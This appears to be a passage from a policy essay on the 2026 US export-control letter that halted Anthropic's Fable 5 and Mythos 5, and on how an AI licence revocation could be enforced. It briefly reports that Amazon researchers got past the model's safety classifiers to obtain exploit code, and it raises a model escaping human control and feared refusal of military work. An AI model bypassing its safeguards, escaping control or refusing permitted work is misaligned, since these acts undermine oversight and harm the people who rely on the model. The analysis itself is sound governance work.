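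The letter pre-empted the order's process. The classified tests could not yet have existed on 12 June, and the order gave the Commerce Department only a consultative role in designing them.

### Three days on the market

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organisations that use it to defend computer systems. Fable 5 is the public version. Its safeguards include classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests. Anyone who bypassed these safeguards could, in principle, gain the hacking abilities of Mythos 5.

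Amazon researchers reported finding a way round them. In their tests, Fable 5 identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to the administration, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026).

An unnamed official gave the administration's version in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 12 June. The official said that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, so Commerce sent the letter. Anthropic doesn't mention any such request in its statements of 12 and 30 June.

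The letter arrived on a Friday evening and left Anthropic no time to argue. The law firm HSF Kramer says the company had 90 minutes to comply, while Anthropic says the order took effect immediately.

### How an "is informed" letter works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, controls exports mostly by publishing lists of goods, software and technology that need a licence. Exporters check these lists before a sale. BIS can also use an "is informed" letter to tell one company, usually in private, that it needs a licence for a named item or activity, even if the lists don't require one. The company breaks the law if it then goes ahead without a licence.

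Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. The letters often come before a public rule on the same subject.

Lutnick's letter was far broader. It required a licence for exports "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". The requirement covered foreigners inside the United States, because export law can treat giving a foreign national controlled technology as an export, called a "deemed export", even if nothing crosses a border. Anthropic's foreign employees therefore lost access too.

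The letter explained how Anthropic could apply for a licence. But under the regulation Lutnick cited, BIS reviews applications "with a presumption of denial", so applying was unlikely to bring the models back online.

### Why everyone lost access

Anthropic said it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. An internet connection may show that a user is in Boston, but not that the user is a French student. Checking is even harder when people use Anthropic's models through other companies' products, as many do. Because the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties, the only safe way to exclude every foreigner was to shut off access for all users.

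Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that the government knew this and used the export rule to take Fable 5 away from Americans as well. The official who spoke to Axios partly supported this theory by saying that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences. A ban on foreign users alone would not have stopped American criminals from using the model. But the theory is an inference, since a government worried only about foreign spies might have sent the same letter.

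HSF Kramer notes that Anthropic later changed its privacy policy so it could collect information about users' citizenship. If Anthropic can now check nationality, a similar future letter might shut out only foreigners.

### Did Commerce have the power to do this?

The government didn't publish the letter, so early commentators had to guess at its legal basis. Just Security suggested the Commerce Department's powers over weapons of mass destruction. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two other grounds in the letter: a statute on emerging technologies and a regulation on foreign military intelligence.

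The statute, section 4817 of title 50 of the U.S. Code, lets the Secretary of Commerce control exports of technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)", and to do so by informing a person that a licence is required. Subsection (a) sets up a process in which several departments identify important new technologies, with a period for public comment. The statute therefore allows letters only about technology that has been through this process. Unless officials had already identified models like Fable 5 in that way, the statute doesn't seem to support the letter.

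The regulation, 15 CFR 744.22 (BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*), lets Commerce issue a letter when there is an "unacceptable risk" that an item will end up in military-intelligence use in China, Russia or several other listed countries. It covers diversion as well as direct use. Someone in Canada could pass a model's answers to someone in China, so a worldwide restriction has some logic. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government some factual basis for concern, but says that applying the regulation to every foreign person in the world is unprecedented.

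Another difficulty is the regulation's definition of "military-intelligence end use", which means developing, running, repairing or otherwise working on certain kinds of military equipment that support an armed force's intelligence service. A foreign spy who used Fable 5 to find holes in a bank's software would be doing something dangerous, but that wouldn't obviously fit the definition.

Both grounds also depend on treating the use of a model over the internet as an export, even though the customer never receives the weights. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that remote access to software is not an export if the customer doesn't receive the software's code or other controlled technology. Those opinions were still on its website in June 2026. Congress was also considering a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would give BIS power over remote access. Mayer Brown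 takes the bill as a sign that BIS lacked that power, but the bill is weaker evidence than the opinions because legislators sometimes spell out a power that an agency already has.

The letter's legal basis looks doubtful, but a court might still have upheld it, since judges tend to be wary of second-guessing the government on national security.

### What a court could have reviewed

Section 4821 of title 50 of the U.S. Code removes most of a company's usual protection by exempting export-control decisions from large parts of the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how federal agencies behave, with exceptions that concern penalties. The exempted parts include section 558, which normally gives a licence holder a warning and a second chance, and sections 701 to 706, which let people ask a court to set aside an agency's decision because it is arbitrary or unlawful. Anthropic therefore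 had no right to a warning under that Act and could not have used the most common kind of lawsuit against an agency.

Some lawsuits remain possible. Congress can't remove the constitutional right to due process by statute, and a company can still try to argue that an official exceeded the powers Congress granted. Legion LegalTech, an American company that used Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, made the second argument when it asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the directive on 23 June, The Next Web (2026) reported. Legion dropped the case once the models were back online, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from the firm that represented it.

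Anthropic never sued over the letter. HSF Kramer suggests that negotiation may get companies faster and better results than litigation, which is probably good advice for a company losing money every day. But without a lawsuit, Commerce could send the same letter to another developer with no court ruling on whether the first one was legal.

### How serious was the flaw?

Anthropic complained on 12 June that the letter contained no details of the security concern and that officials had provided only verbal evidence. It said the vulnerabilities in the demonstration it had seen were minor and already known. The US government had helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the launch.

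Anthropic then ran its own tests and found that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including its own small model Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the code that exploited one of the vulnerabilities. If these results are right, the letter kept foreigners from getting help that they could easily get elsewhere.

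Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the flaw, since it had recently filed for a stock market listing and its latest valuation was above $900 billion. Its account also changed slightly, as it did not mention the exploit code until 30 June. But it gave results for particular models, so the government could check them. Anthropic says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

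The administration talked more about Anthropic's conduct than about the flaw. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the government's concerns (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Officials also said Anthropic had failed to respond seriously after Amazon's warning.

The government had a reasonable case for acting quickly. A large technology company had warned that the safeguards on a widely available model could be bypassed. Those safeguards kept the public from using abilities that Anthropic would share only with selected organisations, and if there was one way round them, there might have been others. The government's own systems were also exposed, according to a Reuters report of 24 June, cited by HSF Kramer, that Anthropic's Mythos model had found vulnerabilities in classified government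 systems.

The dates are consistent with officials wanting time to repair those systems. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that Executive Order 14409 gave agencies until 2 July to strengthen their cyber defences. Commerce lifted the controls two days before that deadline. The timing may be a coincidence, since Anthropic had also finished a technical fix by then.

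This case supports a pause of a few days better than an eighteen-day pause. Urgency also doesn't explain why Lutnick couldn't describe the problem in the letter, when Anthropic needed that information to fix it.

### Twelve questions from Congress

On 18 June two Democrats, Sam Liccardo and Ted Lieu, and two Republicans, Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, wrote to Lutnick. They asked for answers by 26 June. Their letter, from Rep. Liccardo's office (2026), asks mainly about procedure:

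- Do other public models have the same capability, and has the department tested all of them against the same standard?
- Which technical evaluations did the department rely on, and who carried them out?
- When did officials first raise their concerns with Anthropic, and did they give it the facts and a chance to fix the problem?
- What criteria would the department use to restore access, who would decide, and when?

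They also asked whether the department had followed section 4817's process for identifying new technologies, though they cited the wrong paragraph. Obernolte later wrote the FRONTIER Act, whose procedure for emergency orders addresses several of these concerns.

Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary who runs BIS, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July that the letter had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one (S&P Global, 2026). The Departments of State, Defense and Energy review applications for export licences, but "is informed" letters don't necessarily go through that review. Kessler's position is a fair reading of the military-intelligence regulation, which mentions only BIS, but it is hard to reconcile with section 4817, which requires an interagency process first.

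Kessler would not confirm or deny that Jassy had contacted the White House. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, but on the government's evaluation of the risks. When members asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, Kessler said such work belonged to CAISI. It is unclear from his answer whether CAISI had examined Amazon's finding before 12 June or only afterwards.

Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the government was making major policy through private letters to individual companies. Kessler said he expected more rules on releasing frontier models, but told a Republican member that he didn't think more regulation "equates to more national security".

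### How the models came back

Tom Brown, one of Anthropic's founders, met Lutnick and other senior officials during the negotiations. The officials told Anthropic that the restrictions would end once it had dealt with the security concerns, according to Fortune (2026).

Lutnick first eased the restrictions on 26 June, in a second letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He allowed organisations on an attached list to use Mythos 5, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's, but reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5 stayed offline. Mythos 5 had weaker safeguards, so its earlier return makes sense only because the government had approved its users one by one.

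To get Fable 5 back online, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocks harmless requests from programmers more often than before. Anthropic also promised to give the government early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, report serious ways round its safeguards, and provide staff and compute for government testing.

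No AI statute required any of these promises. Anthropic says some of them build on nearly two years of earlier cooperation, so the letter wasn't the only reason for them. But Anthropic made them while two of its most valuable products were under government restrictions, and there was no published standard for what would be enough.

### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

The administration intervened before the launch of the next major model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Two White House offices asked OpenAI to release it only to a small group of government-approved partners at first. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

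OpenAI agreed, and began the limited release on 26 June. It said it didn't want this kind of process to become "the long-term default", according to RANE (2026), a risk-analysis firm. CAISI ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July OpenAI announced that everyone would get access on 9 July, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 8 July reported.

OpenAI was legally free to refuse, but it had just seen Anthropic lose two models in an evening. Kessler later made the threat fairly plain when he told Congress that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they didn't follow the route in the executive order.

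Critics on the left and right call this a de facto licensing system. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued on 26 June that the "voluntary" order had created an involuntary system. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, warned that departing from the president's pro-innovation strategy was dangerous, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026).

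The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* adds that the administration reportedly finished the order's framework in early August but declined to publish it. Its author wrote in October that the framework was still secret, so outsiders didn't know which models it covered (Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*). The article's most worrying example is a hypothetical in which a president uses secret rules to give one political party early access to a powerful model before an election and deny it to the other.

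No law requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model, so "licensing" is not quite the right word. A developer that ignored a request might never hear from Commerce again. But BIS can send a letter in an afternoon, and the applicable regulation sets a presumption that it will refuse a licence. A cautious company will therefore ask first. It then has to wait for approval, which is the main burden of a licensing system, without published criteria or a formal decision to appeal.

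The Center for American Progress accepts that another administration might also have acted against Mythos. It suggests that Congress provide a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure and access to the courts.

### Was it retaliation?

Some commentators suspected that the June letter was punishment for Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Anthropic's contracts did not let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for "lethal autonomous warfare", according to a court opinion summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Early in 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department that its AI contracts must allow "any lawful use". In February he gave Anthropic three days to accept similar wording, and the company refused.

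On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth said the Pentagon would label the company a supply-chain risk. *Anthropic Designated a "Supply Chain Risk"* (Mortlock, Mosman and Levine, 2026) points out that neither man cited any legal authority. Formal notices followed on 4 March. Two days later the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

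The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two procurement laws, and Anthropic had to challenge the designations in different courts. A federal judge in California blocked one designation in March, finding that it was probably arbitrary and contrary to law, according to the law firm A&O Shearman. In August she ruled that it was "illegal and baseless" and amounted to "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*).

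In April the federal appeals court in Washington refused to pause the other designation, though it accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*, 2026). On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that Claude posed a national-security risk, according to Bot Mutiny. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude so it wouldn't perform national-security work (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). Anthropic said it was considering further review.

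The California ruling is serious evidence that part of the administration had punished Anthropic for its opinions only months before the June letter. The Washington ruling suggests that officials could also have had a genuine security concern about the company. Neither case was about the letter, which came from the Commerce Department. Commerce feared that Claude would help foreign militaries, whereas the Pentagon had been worried about it refusing to help the American military.

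The administration restricted a model from Anthropic's rival OpenAI within two weeks, which is also evidence against retaliation. But OpenAI received a request before its launch, while Anthropic received an order with a threat of prosecution three days after its launch. The official's claim that Anthropic had refused to pause would explain the difference, if it is true.

Officials seem more likely to have reacted hurriedly to Amazon's warning than to have acted out of revenge, though the bad relationship may well have made them less patient. It is hard to be sure without a public statement of reasons. The judge in California could test the Pentagon's reasons partly because the Administrative Procedure Act applied, but section 4821 would have kept Anthropic from using that Act against the June letter.

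## How could a revocation be enforced against an AI developer?

A regulator could find out within minutes whether a developer had switched off its public service, but might never be certain that every copy of the model had been deleted. In Massachusetts, the company's officers went on governing for nineteen months after the court annulled the charter. An AI developer's engineers could likewise keep using a model internally after customers had lost access.

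An order would have to work in six places:

| Where | Who must act | How to check | What could still happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public service | The developer and companies that resell the model | Try to use it | The developer uses the model itself |
| Internal use | The developer's staff | Inspections, computer logs, whistleblowers | A few people run a hidden copy |
| Next training run | The developer and its data centres | Power use, chip records, inspections | Smaller runs, or runs abroad |
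| Cloud and chip suppliers | Cloud companies and chipmakers | Audits of customer and sales records | Work on chips the developer already owns |
| Partners' copies | Each partner | Signed statements, logs, inspections | Someone uses a copy that nobody recorded |
| Published copies | Download sites and cloud companies | Searches for public copies | Anyone who has the files keeps using them |

### Inside the developer

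Closing the public service is mostly a matter of willingness, as Anthropic showed when it disabled two models in one evening in June 2026. Internal use is much harder to police because running a model takes far less equipment than training it. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) estimates that a model trained on 10,000 or 100,000 chips can run on a cluster of only a few. A regulator watching for large, busy data centres could easily miss such a small cluster.

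Enforcing a revocation would require people inside the company. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) compares dozens of ways to restrict AI and finds no technical obstacle to inspecting data centres or protecting whistleblowers. Barnett also suggests stationing inspectors permanently at the developer's sites, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does at power stations. An inspector could compare the list of running programs with the list of permitted models. But the inspector would depend on the company's own records, so an engineer who knew that a banned model was still running would be at least as valuable.

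A developer's next training run is easier to detect. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reports that software has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic. That result comes from data centres whose operators have no reason to hide anything, and nobody has systematically tested the method on operators who do. Electricity use alone isn't enough to tell AI training from a large climate simulation.

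Large training runs may also matter less each year. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 annually. If the factor were 10, a model that takes 10^25 FLOP to train today would take 10^24 next year. A revocation that banned only runs above a fixed size would become weaker the longer it lasted, and the regulator would have to keep lowering the limit.

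### Cloud companies and chipmakers

Many developers rent some or all of their computers, so the state could also give orders to the companies that own them. *Beyond Training*, a 2026 paper on governing AI models in use, cites a proposal for cloud companies to act as "securers, record-keepers, verifiers, and enforcers". In practice, the law would require a cloud company to do roughly this:

- check who its large customers are and what they want the computers for
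- record how much computing each of them uses
- report suspicious activity to the regulator
- refuse service to a developer that has no licence

Cloud companies already suspend customers' accounts for other reasons, so Ansari considers this kind of cut-off usable now. Identity checks need more work, mainly because a customer might split a job across several providers, none of which would see the whole job. The providers would have to share information or report to one authority. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that regulators inspect the providers' customer records and usage logs, so that officials could add up a customer's use across providers.

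*Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) notes objections that such identity checks conflict with privacy rules, and doubts that close monitoring of customers would be legal or commercially viable at the required scale. The checks also suit training better than everyday use. A training customer is usually a large company that books thousands of chips for weeks, whereas a model in use may receive constant small automated requests from around the world, as *Beyond Training* (2026) points out.

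The bigger gap is that a cloud company can't cut off computers it doesn't own. Some leading developers have their own data centres, and Google and Amazon both rent out computers and train models. If one of these companies lost its licence, the regulator would be asking it to cut off its own access to computers.

Chipmakers have less immediate influence. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests giving developers access to the newest chips only if they accept regulation. Losing that access would hurt a developer within a year or two, as its rivals bought better equipment, but the developer could still use the chips it already had.

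The state also has to know where those chips are. One method is to send a chip a signal from a trusted computer and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that takes a thousandth of a second must come from within 150 kilometres. In March 2026, a US House committee unanimously passed the Chip Security Act, a bill that would require location checks on exported AI chips, according to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026).

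The industry's main trade association called the bill's requirements "potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, said that staff of the chipmaker Nvidia had privately told him they could meet them (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)). Nvidia never put this in writing and didn't respond to requests for comment. Foster's account is plausible, since the method needs only a chip that can prove its identity and answer a message. In early December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, signalled support for a group of chip bills that legislators wanted to add to the annual defence bill (Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026)). Even if location checks become law, a regulator won't be able to use them to find out what a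 chip is doing, only where it is.

### Licences inside the chip

Some researchers want to build the licence into the chip itself. A chip licence in this sense is a short digital message that allows one chip to do a set amount of computing. It is separate from the legal licence that the developer holds, though the state could make one depend on the other. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, describe the main parts, and *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024) gives a simple version of the process:

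1. The regulator writes a message containing the chip's identity number, a licence number and an allowance. It signs the message with a secret digital key.
2. The chip uses a matching public key, stored where nobody can change it, to confirm that the signature is genuine. It also checks that the message is meant for this chip and that nobody has used it before.
3. The chip adds the allowance to a meter.
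4. The meter counts down as the chip works. A convenient unit is the clock cycle, the basic tick of a processor, which every AI chip can already count.
5. When the meter reaches zero, the chip stops or slows down until it receives another licence.

If a chip needs new messages from the regulator to keep running, the regulator can revoke permission by not sending the next one. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, consider this the only reliable kind of remote off switch. A chip's owner controls what information reaches it and could block an order to stop, but blocking messages wouldn't keep this chip running. Legally, this is a non-renewal, even if its purpose is to enforce a revocation.

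How quickly it works depends on the size of the allowance. In an example with invented figures, a developer has 10,000 chips, each of which runs at a billion clock cycles per second and performs 10^15 FLOP per second. The regulator revokes permission just after renewing every chip's licence.

| | Allowance worth 30 days at full speed | Allowance worth 3 days at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| Clock cycles per licence | 2,592 trillion | 259 trillion |
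| Computing still possible after revocation | 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP | 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Licences the regulator issues in a year | About 122,000 | About 1.2 million |

After losing permission, a developer with the larger allowance could still train an entirely new model above the EU's 10^25 threshold, while one with the smaller allowance would get about a quarter of the way. The allowance is measured in computation rather than time, so a developer that ran its chips at half speed could make three days' worth last six. It could keep going for longer still if its chips had spare licences in storage, which the 2024 design would allow so that a late delivery didn't interrupt work. But small allowances are risky for honest users, because a fault at the regulator's office could stop a data centre within three days.

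The regulator must also decide what happens when the meter reaches zero. In one scheme that Ansari describes, an unlicensed chip drops to 1% of its normal performance. In the example, the 10,000 chips would then do the work of 100, and a training run of 10^25 FLOP would take more than three years. This would effectively stop training, but 100 chips' worth of computing might still be plenty to run a finished model.

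### How close are chip licences?

Parts of the technology already exist. Many personal computers refuse to start if their basic software lacks a genuine signature, and Intel sells licences that unlock extra functions on some of its chips. However, O'Gara and colleagues call research on licensing AI chips "nascent", and Barnett and colleagues say that governance mechanisms built into hardware have no working prototypes. Ansari relays an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. On that estimate, a programme that began today would take between five and a half and eight years, and data centres would keep installing chips without the feature in the meantime. Changing only the software built into existing chips would be quicker but less secure.

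Security is difficult because the possible attacker owns the chip and can open it, whereas most chip security protects owners from outsiders. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes putting thousands of tiny security blocks on each chip. Each block would check for permission separately and disable an essential function if permission was missing. Petrie and colleagues prefer a sealed case containing the AI chip and a second processor that checks everything going in or out. If anyone tampered with the case, it would erase the chip's secret keys and could disable the chip permanently. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version would work, but expect strong physical security to take "several years".

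A domestic licensing system may need less than this, because the most demanding designs are for treaties between rival states, which can't send police into each other's data centres. Ansari argues that even treaties should aim to make tampering detectable rather than impossible, as nuclear inspections do. A national regulator could rely on seals and surprise visits, with heavy penalties for a broken seal.

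The more serious objection is that chip licences would give too much power to whoever issues them. An official could shut down a company by doing nothing, without giving reasons or making a decision that the company could appeal. Ball objects that chip-level controls would amount to a government-mandated security weakness in every advanced AI chip and, at worst, would let the government monitor all AI computing.

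Petrie and colleagues accept that a worldwide system would have significant potential for abuse, and suggest limits. Several governments might have to approve the rules or sign the licences. The chip could also have baseline rules, which they compare to a bill of rights, allowing certain harmless work whatever the issuer does. However, nobody could reliably force owners to correct a mistake in the baseline rules.

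Requiring several signatures protects against one hostile government, but it could also let one government keep a dangerous developer running by refusing to agree to a shutdown. Within one country, it would probably be simpler to make the regulator keep issuing chip licences until it had formally revoked the developer's legal licence, so that the developer would at least have a formal decision to challenge.

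### Copies outside the developer

Some partners hold a model's weights to offer the model to their own customers. The regulator can demand a list of these partners and order each to stop offering the model. A licence could require developers to keep this list up to date from the start, since they are unlikely to produce an honest one during a crisis. Barnett thinks authorities might prevent further spread from a limited group, but says it would be extremely difficult to verify that nobody had made another copy.

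The sealed device that Petrie and colleagues propose could also help here by encrypting the weights so that only approved devices could read them. A partner could then use its copy only on equipment whose permission the regulator could withdraw. This might be the best long-term way to control partners' copies, though it depends on the same unfinished technology.

Enforcing a revocation against a developer would not disable copies of model weights it has already published. Anyone who downloads the weights has a complete copy of the model that runs without contacting the developer. The developer can't see who is using it, and can fix a fault only by publishing a new version and hoping people adopt it. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b has had more than three million downloads a month from a single website, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*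 (2026).

The state could still order websites to remove the files and cloud companies not to run the model, which would reach most ordinary businesses. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that the largest open-weight models need substantial computing power and expertise to run, so not everyone with the files could use them. But well-equipped users could, and they may include the people the state is most worried about.

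A developer must get permission before it publishes a model's weights because, as Tse and colleagues point out, a model can't be closed again once it has been opened. They conclude that developers should set stricter safety limits for models they intend to publish. Their view has some credibility because one of the two organisations behind the framework, the Chinese company Z.AI, publishes the weights of its own models. A regulator could require a period of hosted use before publication, while it could still withdraw the model.

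This caution has drawbacks, because researchers need the weights for some safety work, and hospitals or small firms may want a model that keeps their data on site. Refusing permission also achieves little if an equally capable model is already available. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI found that the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model on a test of biological knowledge, but other open models scored about the same (*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026)). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that small increases in risk can still add up if regulators compare each new model only with the one before.

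Barnett would go further and stop governments and companies from training catastrophically dangerous models at all, because nobody can prove that a trained model no longer exists. This argument holds if rival states need proof of each other's good behaviour. It is less convincing for a national regulator worried about a flawed product, because the regulator can accept some uncertainty about old copies if nobody is selling the model.

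### Fines, court orders and inspectors

Until chip licences exist, enforcement will depend on people obeying orders. Daily fines are a common way to encourage compliance, but they have to be large. The FRONTIER Act's fine of $10,000 a day would add only about 1% to the costs of the smallest developers it covers, which spend an average of more than $900,000 a day on AI. A fine for running a revoked model would have to exceed what the model earned in a day, or the company could pay it and keep running the model.

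An injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something, is stronger because people who defy it can go to prison for contempt of court. It also gives employees a clear reason to refuse an illegal instruction. The drawback is that the regulator must persuade a judge, though in an emergency a judge can act within hours.

The law could also make senior officers personally liable. A chief executive might be less willing to risk prison than the shareholders' money. The fairest version would probably require a named officer to certify that the company had shut down the model, as heads of listed American companies already certify financial reports, and would punish only officers who knew the certification was false. Liability for honest mistakes would make officers afraid to report a forgotten copy of the model.

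All these penalties depend on someone discovering the breach. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents from developers and evaluate their models, with access to source code if necessary. Article 101 of the EU AI Act sets the same maximum fine for refusing these requests as for breaking the main rules, which for a large company is 3% of worldwide turnover. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) calculates that 3% would be more than €9 billion for Google's parent company. Equal maximums are sensible because a lower one for refusing would give a company hiding a serious breach a reason to keep inspectors out.

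The European Commission also needs enough staff with technical expertise. Christoph describes the unit that oversees the most powerful models as small, and cites a recommendation that it and related teams grow to at least 160 people by 2030. For now the Commission prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" and to use its formal powers only if these fail. That is reasonable when a company cooperates, but if it doesn't, a small office will rely heavily on insiders for information. A whistleblower law would need to protect employees from dismissal and override any confidentiality agreement that stopped them from talking to the regulator.

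### Shutting down without causing more harm

Deleting the weights as a last step can't be undone if the developer wins an appeal, and the regulator can't confirm that every copy is gone. Training involves many copies on many chips, and developers save more along the way. The weights of the largest open models take up only about a terabyte, roughly the capacity of an ordinary laptop's drive. Barnett calls verifiable deletion "an unsolved problem" and recommends continued surveillance of a developer that has trained a catastrophically dangerous model.

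While an appeal is possible, putting the model in custody is usually better than deleting it. The developer would give an encrypted copy to a custodian, such as a court or a government laboratory, give the key to somebody else and delete all other copies. Neither holder could then run the model alone. The state has similar powers over a closed nuclear plant's fuel. A custodian would attract thieves, so for an extremely dangerous model the risk of keeping even one copy might outweigh the unfairness of deleting it before the appeal.

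Records need separate protection because an appeal court would want the test results, usage logs, the company's messages with the regulator, and the exact version of the model that officials tested. The company has a reason to discard records that hurt its case, and so do the officials if they made a mistake. Both should have to deposit copies with the court when the order takes effect. The secretary of the Massachusetts company withheld its records from the new government for reasons of conscience, and landowners suffered as a result.

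After a revocation, a hospital that used the model to sort urgent scans might have to bring back staff who had moved to other work. The regulator could give named users a few more months with a version that did only that job. Petrie and colleagues' baseline rules could enforce this by letting a chip keep running one approved task after its general licence expired. They warn, however, that a model's full dangers may emerge only long after it is approved, so the exemption should expire too.

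Whether to grant such an exemption depends on the reason for the revocation. If the model gave strangers instructions for making weapons, a hospital's restricted version would do no harm. If officials feared that the model might escape human control, every running copy could be dangerous, and patients would have to rely on whatever backup the hospital had prepared. It therefore makes sense to require a backup plan before a hospital starts to depend on a licensed model. Widespread dependence would also make officials reluctant to revoke a licence at all, which Barnett counts among the ways governments could lose their power to restrain AI.

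### Moving to another company or country

A revocation binds the company that held the licence, but the people who built the model can resign and do the same work elsewhere. An order that covers the model and anyone who acquires it can stop a developer from selling the weights to a rival or moving them to a subsidiary, but the law can't reasonably stop engineers from using what they know. Barnett and colleagues include tracking key researchers' locations and employers among the possible measures, and Barnett suggests regular interviews about their work. Such monitoring might be practical, since few people can advance the most capable models, but it would severely intrude on people who had broken no law.

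A developer could move its model weights abroad much faster than its chips. Moving tens of thousands of chips would take months, because they are heavy and need a building with an enormous supply of electricity. Sending a terabyte of weights over a one-gigabit-per-second connection would take a little over two hours. Export controls can make the transfer a crime, but only an order that arrives before the transfer can prevent it. A regulator that expected a developer to send its weights abroad would have to freeze transfers before or when it announced its decision.

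A developer that moved abroad would still need customers. The country it left could forbid local companies to sell its services and ask allies to do the same. Such sales bans would badly hurt a business that earned most of its money in that country, but would matter much less to a developer sponsored by a foreign government. This is why Barnett thinks lasting restraint requires an agreement between the United States and China.

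## What safeguards would a revocable AI licence need?

A revocable AI licence would need two procedures. In an ordinary case, the regulator should give the developer written reasons and time to fix the problem, and an independent tribunal should decide before the developer loses anything important. In an emergency, the regulator should be able to stop a model immediately, but the suspension should end within days unless a judge confirms it. The Massachusetts case is a good argument for the ordinary procedure but is little help with the emergency one.

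### How far does the comparison with 1684 hold?

Charters and AI licences are both conditional grants whose conditions people argue about. The Massachusetts Bay Company thought that "absolute power" to punish ruled out appeals to the king, but the Crown disagreed. In June 2026 Anthropic and the government disagreed about how serious a flaw in a model's safeguards had to be, though Anthropic held no licence whose wording could settle the dispute.

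The holder of a charter or licence usually knows more than the authority that granted it. Charles II's ministers learned about Boston from letters that were at least two months old, and an AI regulator learns about a model largely from the company that built it. Both therefore rely on informants, who may have something to gain. Edward Randolph earned commissions from enforcing the laws he accused the Massachusetts company of breaking. Amazon, whose researchers reported the flaw in Anthropic's Fable 5, trains competing models. But it is also one of Anthropic's biggest investors and stood to lose money from a shutdown, so its warning deserves more trust than Randolph's accusations.

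The authority can also gain from revocation. The Crown ended up with a governor of its own choosing and a veto over the colony's laws. The US government got promises of early access to models, staff and compute. Such gains give officials a reason to threaten revocation when the holder has done little wrong, though they don't prove bad faith in either case.

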